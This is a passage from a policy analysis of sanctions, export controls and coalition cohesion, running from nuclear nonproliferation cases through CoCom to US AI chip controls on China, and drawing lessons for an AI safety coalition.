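De Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation, so sanctions probably contributed to his decision to give up nuclear weapons. But most of the sanctions were a response to apartheid, not to the bombs. The military danger had also shrunk, because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region. Some historians suspect that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government.

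Libya agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after more than a decade of sanctions. The UN had first imposed sanctions because of the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and American sanctions were keeping investment and equipment from Libya's oil industry. The United States had also invaded Iraq nine months before Libya's decision, and in October American and British officials had intercepted a shipment of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, bound for Libya.

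Any of these could have tipped the decision, and Libya was giving up less than South Africa had, since many of its centrifuges were still in boxes. The United States rewarded Libya by lifting most US sanctions in 2004. But in 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal. North Korea's government concluded that he should have kept his programme.

### Countries that went ahead

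Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, just after losing a war with India in which Bangladesh, home to about half of Pakistan's population, became independent. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said years earlier that his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but withdrew under American pressure in 1978. Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had taken centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands, and his agents bought parts from companies across Europe.

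The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979. At the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against it. By 1981 Washington was offering Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. It made no other serious cut until 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and when Pakistan could probably already build a bomb. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, days after India tested again.

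The penalties on Pakistan were therefore weakest in the years when they might have mattered most. But Pakistan feared India so much that steadier pressure might have failed too.

The UN sanctions on North Korea, usually counted as a failure, came late. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over nuclear weapons only after North Korea had tested one in October 2006, and the harshest in 2016 and 2017, when the country already had several bombs. China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, limited the pressure because it did not want the government next door to collapse.

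A bargain struck in 1994 had worked better for a while. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. It kept its known plutonium plants shut for eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. The reactors were never close to finished. This partial success depended on inspectors watching particular buildings, and uranium enrichment is easier to hide than plutonium production.

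### Iran

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, unlike outsiders that never signed. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons, though American intelligence agencies concluded that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. The MIRI Technical Governance Team uses Iran to show how other countries can repeatedly sabotage a dangerous project.

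The UN began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006, but Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. The pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The other countries lifted most of their nuclear sanctions and let Iran keep a small enrichment programme. Sanctions had helped to produce this compromise, though they had not forced Iran to give up enrichment.

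President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors still found Iran in compliance. A year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched a little further. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the UN sanctions returned in September.

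Bombing damaged Iran's nuclear plants but left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was. By the end of 2025 the coalition that had negotiated the nuclear deal had split, with Russia and China refusing to recognise the renewed sanctions. Iran had learned that keeping an agreement would not necessarily protect it from penalties. An AI coalition would find it hard to recruit a wary government if one of its leading members could restore a chip ban after every election.

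### India's exemption

India never joined the NPT and never let inspectors into all its nuclear facilities. After 1974 it lost most foreign nuclear help, and it built its own reactors slowly and at high cost. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that many of its reactors were running at about half their capacity.

But the United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to reopen nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule on full-scope safeguards. India promised to keep its voluntary pause in nuclear testing and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. It kept its weapons and could still use the other eight reactors to produce material for more.

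Supporters of India's exemption argued, fairly, that partial inspections were better than none, and a uranium shortage had given India a reason to accept them. Yet after waiting 34 years, India got most of what it wanted without signing the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, which suggested that the rules depended on how useful a country was to the United States.

India's exemption suggests that a coalition may not be able to outlast a large outsider. India's market and strategic value grew while it waited, so members had less reason to keep excluding it. If a country such as India or Saudi Arabia refused AI restrictions, chip companies would have even stronger commercial reasons to press for an exception.

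### How often sanctions work

Individual cases can support almost any view of sanctions, so researchers have tried to count how often sanctions succeed. The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful.

They scored each case from one to four on how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. A case with three points on each scale therefore counted as a success, even if the target made only some concessions and military pressure also played a part.

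In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. That would put the success rate at about 4 percent. He rejected the rest for these reasons:

- In 18 cases, force or the threat of it decided the outcome.
- In eight, the target never made the concession.
- Six were ordinary trade disputes, which he did not consider sanctions.
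- In three, the evidence was too weak to decide.

Pape thought sanctions usually fail because modern states can withstand them. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policy. Governments can shift the hardship onto groups with little power, find other suppliers, or make substitutes at home. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power through years of extreme sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s.

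Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed on their own, which few governments expect, while her team was asking whether they contributed to success. Her question is more useful for an AI coalition because every serious plan combines penalties with inspections, rewards or the threat of force. But Pape's recount is a good reason not to treat the one-third figure as the chance that a chip ban alone would change a country's policy.

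Sanctions have also succeeded more often when the demand was modest. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) found that they succeeded in about half of the cases with modest goals, such as the release of a prisoner, and in about three in ten when the goal was to weaken a country's military capability. Requiring companies to test their models is closer to a modest goal, while demanding that a country give up the race to ASI is closer to weakening its military, at least if its government expects ASI to make it militarily dominant.

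### The successes that never become sanctions

These counts leave out many governments that gave in before sanctions began, because a government that knows it will face a penalty it can't bear has no reason to wait. The governments that end up under sanctions tend to be those that care most about the disputed policy or can cope best, which researchers call a selection effect.

Suppose 100 governments would build a forbidden weapon if nobody penalised them. Because of the known penalty, 70 never start. Another 20 start but give up when other countries threaten them. The last ten carry on and face sanctions, and one of those eventually stops. The apparent success rate depends on which governments a researcher includes:

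| Governments counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those under sanctions | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Those threatened or under sanctions | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| All that wanted the weapon | 91 of 100 | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in real disputes. Many attempts at economic pressure stop at the threat, and targets concede significantly more in those cases than when sanctions follow. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi have since compiled a much larger set of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody had to carry out.

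Several of these early successes involved nuclear technology. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. The United States threatened to withhold loans for nuclear power and hinted that the military alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for its defence, also gave up suspicious nuclear work under American pressure in 1977 and again in 1988.

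Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions explains part of the slowdown in the spread of nuclear weapons. He finds that after the United States wrote the threat of automatic penalties into law in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States rarely started weapons programmes. The countries that did start programmes mostly had little to lose from American sanctions, which is why sanctions often failed once imposed.

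This account is persuasive, but it can be overstated. Most countries have never wanted nuclear weapons, so Costa Rica's lack of them is not a success for American sanctions. Threats also succeed more often when the demand is small. The true success rate is higher than the rate for sanctions alone, but the historical record does not allow a precise figure.

For AI, the selection effect means that China is a poor guide to how most outsiders would respond, because it has the strongest reasons to resist and the best chance of replacing what it loses. Brazil or Indonesia might change its plans after a private warning from its chip suppliers, and few people outside the governments involved would hear about it.

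### Which conditions matter most

The cases are too few and too different for a precise ranking, but they suggest an order. From most to least important, exclusion has worked best when:

1. **The outsider did not think it needed the technology to survive.** Pakistan and North Korea were poor and depended heavily on foreign help, but neither gave in. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil changed course after the danger from their rivals had faded. Most countries meet this condition for AI today, since they are not trying to build frontier models for their defence. The United States and China may not, and rivalry between them could persuade others that they need powerful AI too.

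2. **It could give up the danger and keep most of the benefits.** CFC users got new refrigerators, and countries under full nuclear safeguards could still have nuclear power. AI only half meets this condition. People can keep using existing models, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build ASI would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI and is not yet part of anyone's economy. They cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe which finds that arms control is most likely to succeed with technology of this kind. But the same general-purpose models that help design medicines may also be steps towards ASI, so a strict limit would cost countries useful technology that has no obvious substitute.

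3. **It depended on the coalition for something it could not easily replace.** South Korea needed American and European customers, and Libya needed foreign investment in its oil fields. China and India needed neither enough to join the ozone treaty without money. A coalition that controlled advanced chips would have this kind of hold over nearly every country except China, and over the United States only if chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan were willing to use it.

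4. **It could trust the coalition to end the penalty.** The ozone treaty spared any outsider that met its limits, while the collapse of the Iran deal showed how quickly a promise of relief can fail. AI does not yet meet this condition, because no safety policy that China could adopt would end the American chip controls.

5. **It knew about the penalty before it had invested heavily.** South Korea cancelled its plutonium plant before it was built, whereas North Korea faced the worst sanctions after it had the bomb. It is too late to discourage China or the United States from building an AI industry, but not most other countries.

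## Whether the members hold together

When a coalition cuts off an outsider, its members lose sales, and some lose far more than others. A ban on chipmaking machines costs the Netherlands and Japan the most, while a ban on high-bandwidth memory falls mainly on South Korea. Each member also has to worry that another will take the orders it turns down. If that happens, the member that kept its promise loses a customer and the outsider still gets its machines.

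The longest example of governments dealing with this problem is from the Cold War, when Western countries jointly controlled their exports to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years.

### CoCom

The United States and several European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. It met in Paris and had no founding treaty, and for years its members barely acknowledged that it existed. Japan joined in 1952. By 1989 the 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

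The members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses. They argued most about the industrial list, because it included computers, machine tools, and telecommunications equipment that their companies wanted to sell. To approve the sale of a listed item, a government usually had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse. For less sensitive goods, it could approve the sale itself and tell the committee.

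This veto kept members from undercutting each other. If the United States turned down a Soviet order for a powerful computer, it could also stop France from filling the order. But changes to the lists also had to be unanimous, so one government could block a new restriction or keep an old one in place.

Members still did not always keep to the agreed controls. From 1952 they controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to end the difference, but the United States refused, and in 1957 Britain dropped the extra controls on its own. Most of the other members soon did the same. Congress had threatened in a 1951 law to end American aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents repeatedly used the law's waivers to spare their allies.

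The United States, whose companies led the world in computers, also wanted exceptions, and in the 1970s it asked for more of them than any other member. Some allies suspected that it used its veto to protect American business. It stopped supporting exceptions for the Soviet Union only after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

### The pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s West Germany, France, Italy and Britain were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks lent money for it, and European companies sold turbines and pipe. The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. Caterpillar lost a large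 order for pipelaying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu.

In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The equipment was not on CoCom's lists, so the allies had never agreed to withhold it. France ordered its companies to deliver the turbines, and so did Britain under Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally. The United States penalised several of the companies, but Reagan gave up and lifted the sanctions in November. Soviet gas began flowing through the new pipeline in 1984.

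European governments particularly resented the exception for American farmers. Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and sales continued throughout the dispute. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of many cases of joint sanctions, the political scientist Lisa Martin found that other countries cooperate more when the leading country accepts substantial costs itself and works through an international organisation. The pipeline sanctions did badly on both counts, since the United States kept its most valuable Soviet trade and acted outside CoCom.

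### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Companies could also break the rules without their governments' knowledge. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom banned the sale of machines this precise, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model.

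In 1985 a former employee of the trading company that handled the deal reported it to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only after the United States pressed them with more evidence. The US Navy believed the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, though the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

The first four machines sold for about $17 million. A Japanese court later gave two Toshiba Machine managers suspended sentences and fined the company two million yen, or about $16,000. The fine was about a thousandth of the sale price, too small to deter such sales. But Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the US Senate voted to ban all of Toshiba's products.

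American companies that depended on Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban, and the law Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. It kept Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company out of the American market for three years and stopped the US government from buying most goods from the parent company. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and hired more inspectors. Norwegian police found that companies in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales.

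An AI coalition would face the same temptation with chips. Belfield's proposed chip registry would make such deception harder, but it wouldn't help if the government responsible for the registry preferred to believe its own companies.

### Wassenaar and the loss of the veto

CoCom closed in March 1994 because its members no longer saw Russia as an enemy and wanted to trade with it. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, and China has never joined.

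Wassenaar's members still agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus, but each decides alone what to export and to whom. If Japan refuses to sell a sensitive machine to a buyer and reports the refusal, the Netherlands can still sell that buyer the same machine. It only has to notify the other members, within 60 days, if the machine is on the sensitive list and Japan has refused essentially the same sale in the past three years.

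| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Adding an item to a list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | For the most sensitive goods, any member can stop the sale | Each member decides for itself |
| When another member has refused the sale | The veto blocks it | The seller may have to report it afterwards |

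Wassenaar's rules let any member block a new restriction, and give members no way to stop another member's sale. Russia has been able to hold up new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and several others therefore introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology without waiting for consensus.

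The MIRI draft is closer to CoCom, because the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment. Allies might find such a veto hard to accept today. Germany and Japan now sell far more to China than West Germany and Japan sold to the Soviet Union, so an American veto would affect their economies much more.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 without first getting its allies to do the same. American manufacturers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research had to turn down Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese companies could still accept. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding, but they never published its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for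 ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It had kept the next generation, extreme ultraviolet machines, out of China since 2019.

The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security concerns, but they also knew that the United States could act without them. Many of their companies' machines contain American parts or depend on American technology, and the United States claims legal control over some foreign products for that reason. Reagan had relied on a similar claim against the pipeline. In December 2024 the United States extended this control to more chipmaking equipment but exempted over 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. An ally with adequate controls could thus keep its companies out of the American licensing system, which is gentler pressure than Reagan used.

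The controls cost the companies less at first than they had feared. ASML expected to lose 10 to 15 percent of its Chinese sales in 2024. But Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy older machines while they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales had already risen from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. By mid-2024, China accounted for nearly half the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. These sales made the restrictions easier for the Netherlands and Japan to bear, though they also let China stockpile machines. ASML has since warned that its Chinese sales would fall sharply in 2026.

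The governments have disagreed most about maintaining the machines already in Chinese factories, which need spare parts and visits from engineers. Since 2022, American citizens have needed permission to help advanced Chinese chip factories. Washington pressed both allies in 2024 to restrict maintenance too, but by the end of the year they had not fully matched the American rules.

In 2026, alignment among the allies still depends on separate national laws. Even the San Francisco Declaration, which Japan signed at the launch and the Netherlands did not, supports cooperation only on enforcing "our respective policies" (in the text that Tulsa Today reproduces). Each signatory keeps the right to decide what to sell, which is much closer to Wassenaar than to CoCom. Washington has also let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China while asking allies to give up sales of their own, so the allies can make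 the same complaint that European governments once made about grain.

Dutch officials have worried that the Netherlands would be the only EU country openly restricting China, and would prefer a common European policy. They had reason to worry in October 2025, when China blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China was responding to a Dutch government order taking control of the company. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers across Europe needed them. The Dutch government suspended the order in November after China began to let shipments resume.

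### An order to choose sides

In August 2026 the United States considered warning the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity against also joining WAICO, China's AI organisation. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the State Department's draft letter said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that Pax Silica membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft didn't mention China by name.

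Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It had joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

There is no public evidence that the State Department sent the letter. A week after the leak, the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kemelova (2026) reported in *Experts* in September that Washington had not decided whether or when to send the letter. On 22 October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both initiatives. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither were most of Pax Silica's other members.

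Kazakhstan apparently saw no need to choose. In October its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised a voluntary accord on superintelligence that Trump had signed with technology companies in Washington. He suggested it could become the basis for a UN treaty, according to Qazinform's *President Tokayev suggests CICA states jointly shape Asia's digital future*.

The United States could put heavy pressure on Kazakhstan by restricting chip exports. RUSI reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and that the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. The country's AI minister also plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Yet the letter, as reported, threatened only exclusion from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan would miss access to the members' shared investment projects much less than it would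 miss the chips.

The United States would also lose by expelling Kazakhstan, one of the members best able to reduce Pax Silica's dependence on China. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American nuclear power companies received that year, according to The Times of Central Asia. A mining company there plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, and the United States uses only about 20.

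A safety coalition probably should not forbid its members to join other blocs. WAICO requires almost nothing of its members, so a country could belong to it and still limit training runs, admit inspectors and refuse to pass on chips. The Times of Central Asia asks whether any particular WAICO commitment conflicts with a Pax Silica project, which is the more useful question. A coalition could write rules against only the conflicts it cares about, for example by forbidding members to re-export chips.

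### Retaliation through minerals

China can also make the members' restrictions expensive for them by limiting its own exports. It produced 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, and is also the dominant producer of refined germanium and mined antimony. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio equipment, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony in flame retardants and some semiconductors. The rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons.

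China tightened its controls in several steps, and later suspended some of them:

| Start | Measure | Buyers affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Every country | Licences still required |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | The United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
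| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | Every country | Outside the suspension agreed in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Wider controls, including on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Every country | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's December 2024 ban on antimony exports to the United States came a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The ban hurt American buyers, but Chinese officials had trouble enforcing it. China also faced the problem of outsiders undercutting a ban, as American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped.

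The licences China imposed in April 2025 did much more damage. They were a response to Trump's tariffs but applied to every country. Within weeks, Ford stopped work at a plant in Chicago and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan, a country that had not raised tariffs on China.

The October 2025 rules went further and would have required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to export products in which controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This was a Chinese version of the American claim over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reports.

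Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States. In return, the United States dropped the threatened tariff. It also agreed to cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

The United States also agreed to delay the Affiliates Rule, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The rule would have extended American export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on a US blacklist. Without it, a blacklisted company can sometimes buy restricted goods through a subsidiary. China therefore won a real concession on export controls, but a limited one, because Trump still refused to sell it Nvidia's best chips of the time.

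The Busan deal also shows how a coalition's leader can put its own interests first. China promised general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). Allies benefited from the suspension of the worldwide October rules, but they took no part in the talks, and the April licence requirements still applied to them.

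In November 2026 both suspensions were about to expire. On 9 November China extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January, the day the wider trade truce ends, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The following week it threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions, but on 24 November it extended the suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended a suspension but had not dismantled its system of export controls.

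The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. Beijing said it reserved the right to respond. It has reasons to wait, because a ban makes its exporters lose sales and foreign buyers start looking for other suppliers. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that new rare earth controls would end the truce. Two-month extensions also let China renew the threat just after Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December.

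An AI coalition that excluded China should expect similar retaliation, and China might not limit it to the country that provoked it. Including China would avoid the problem almost entirely, since no likely outsider has comparable control over these materials.

### Sharing the cost

Members could compensate whichever of them loses most. In an invented example, five countries consider a ban on selling an outsider a machine that only one of them makes. Slowing the outsider is worth 4 to each country. The ban costs the country that makes the machine 6 and the others 1 each. The maker would lose 2 overall, so it prefers to keep selling, although the five together would gain 10.

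If each of the other four pays the maker 1, all five come out ahead by 2. But any one of the four would do better by not paying, because it would keep 3 while the maker still gained 1 and continued the ban. If three of them didn't pay, the maker would lose 1 and start selling again. Members could now free ride on the compensation fund instead of the ban, so they would have to commit their payments before the ban began. Nordhaus similarly warns that side payments invite endless bargaining.

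Sharing supplies may be easier than sharing money. In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because they supported Israel. The next year, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they agreed to share oil if a member lost 7 percent or more of its supply. A reserve of gallium or germanium would cost far less than an oil reserve because countries use so little of them. A reserve would not help with chips like Nexperia's, which come in thousands of types.

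### Joint countermeasures

Members could also promise to retaliate together when an outsider punishes one of them. In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese". The European Union later adopted an anti-coercion law that took effect in December 2023 and lets it respond to such pressure with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts. At least 15 of the 27 EU governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion has taken place. The EU did not use the law in its first two years, even during the rare earth crisis.

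The San Francisco Declaration supports "coordinated efforts" against economic coercion, but has no procedure for deciding when coercion has occurred or how to respond. Automatic measures, such as the "escalation in unison" that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, would make it harder for an outsider to split the coalition. But they would also draw every member into disputes that one of them had started carelessly, as Japan found when it suffered for Trump's tariffs. Governments would probably accept automatic retaliation only in defense of restrictions they had all approved beforehand.

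### Penalties for leaving

CoCom had no formal penalty for a government that left or broke its rules. The members relied on the veto, their fear of the Soviet Union and American protection. An AI coalition could do more by ending a country's membership benefits when it leaves. The MIRI draft's withdrawal rule goes furthest by requiring a departing country to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

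Penalties on companies are easier to carry out than penalties on governments. The Toshiba case suggests that the fine should exceed what the company could earn by cheating, and that other members should be able to investigate if the company's own government does not. Congress softened Toshiba's punishment because American manufacturers needed its parts. A coalition would have the same difficulty with ASML or TSMC, because every member would depend on them too much to shut them out for three years. It would have to impose large fines or prosecute their managers instead.

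The United States would be harder to hold to its promises than other members, since most of them rely on it for chips, models or defence. When it blocked Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The paper recommends that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. A coalition could also require the United States to pay compensation if it broke such a guarantee. Washington would dislike paying, but allies that gave up sales to China at its request would not have to rely only on its goodwill.

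## How far withholding chips slows an outsider

Members will accept lost sales and retaliation more readily if withholding chips slows an outsider down. The best evidence comes from the American chip controls on China, although most other outsiders would find the chips harder to replace than China does.

### Four years of changing rules

The United States first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to advanced AI chips in general. Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips for China, and BIS restricted those too in October 2023. That revision included BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which covered the machines that make chips. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.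 Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the new rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

The most ambitious version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never tested. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

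It also allowed some sales to China. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025 the US administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Rules issued in January capped sales at half the volume sold to American customers and imposed a 25 percent charge, paid to the US government. The think tank CNAS estimated that the cap would allow about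 900,000 chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Few seem to have arrived at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo".

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them abroad. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the wording did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented Chinese customers access to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

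The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its main terms are:

- **Renting.** Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials consider each application case by case.
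- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.
- **Exemption.** The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.
- **Smuggling routes.** Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.
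- **The old rule.** BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Singapore and the Emirates both belong to Pax Silica, the American bloc, so membership does not guarantee unrestricted access to American chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. By the arithmetic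 behind the MIRI draft, 750 H100s could complete a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. The American rule makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it allows some runs that a strict coalition would ban.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS now says its 2023 wording already prohibited this kind of renting. Yet WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and notes that BIS had supported a bill that would let it regulate this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate, and the House of Representatives had passed a revised one by May. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

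### Smuggled chips

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Estimates of this kind convert all chips into the number of H100s with the same total speed.)

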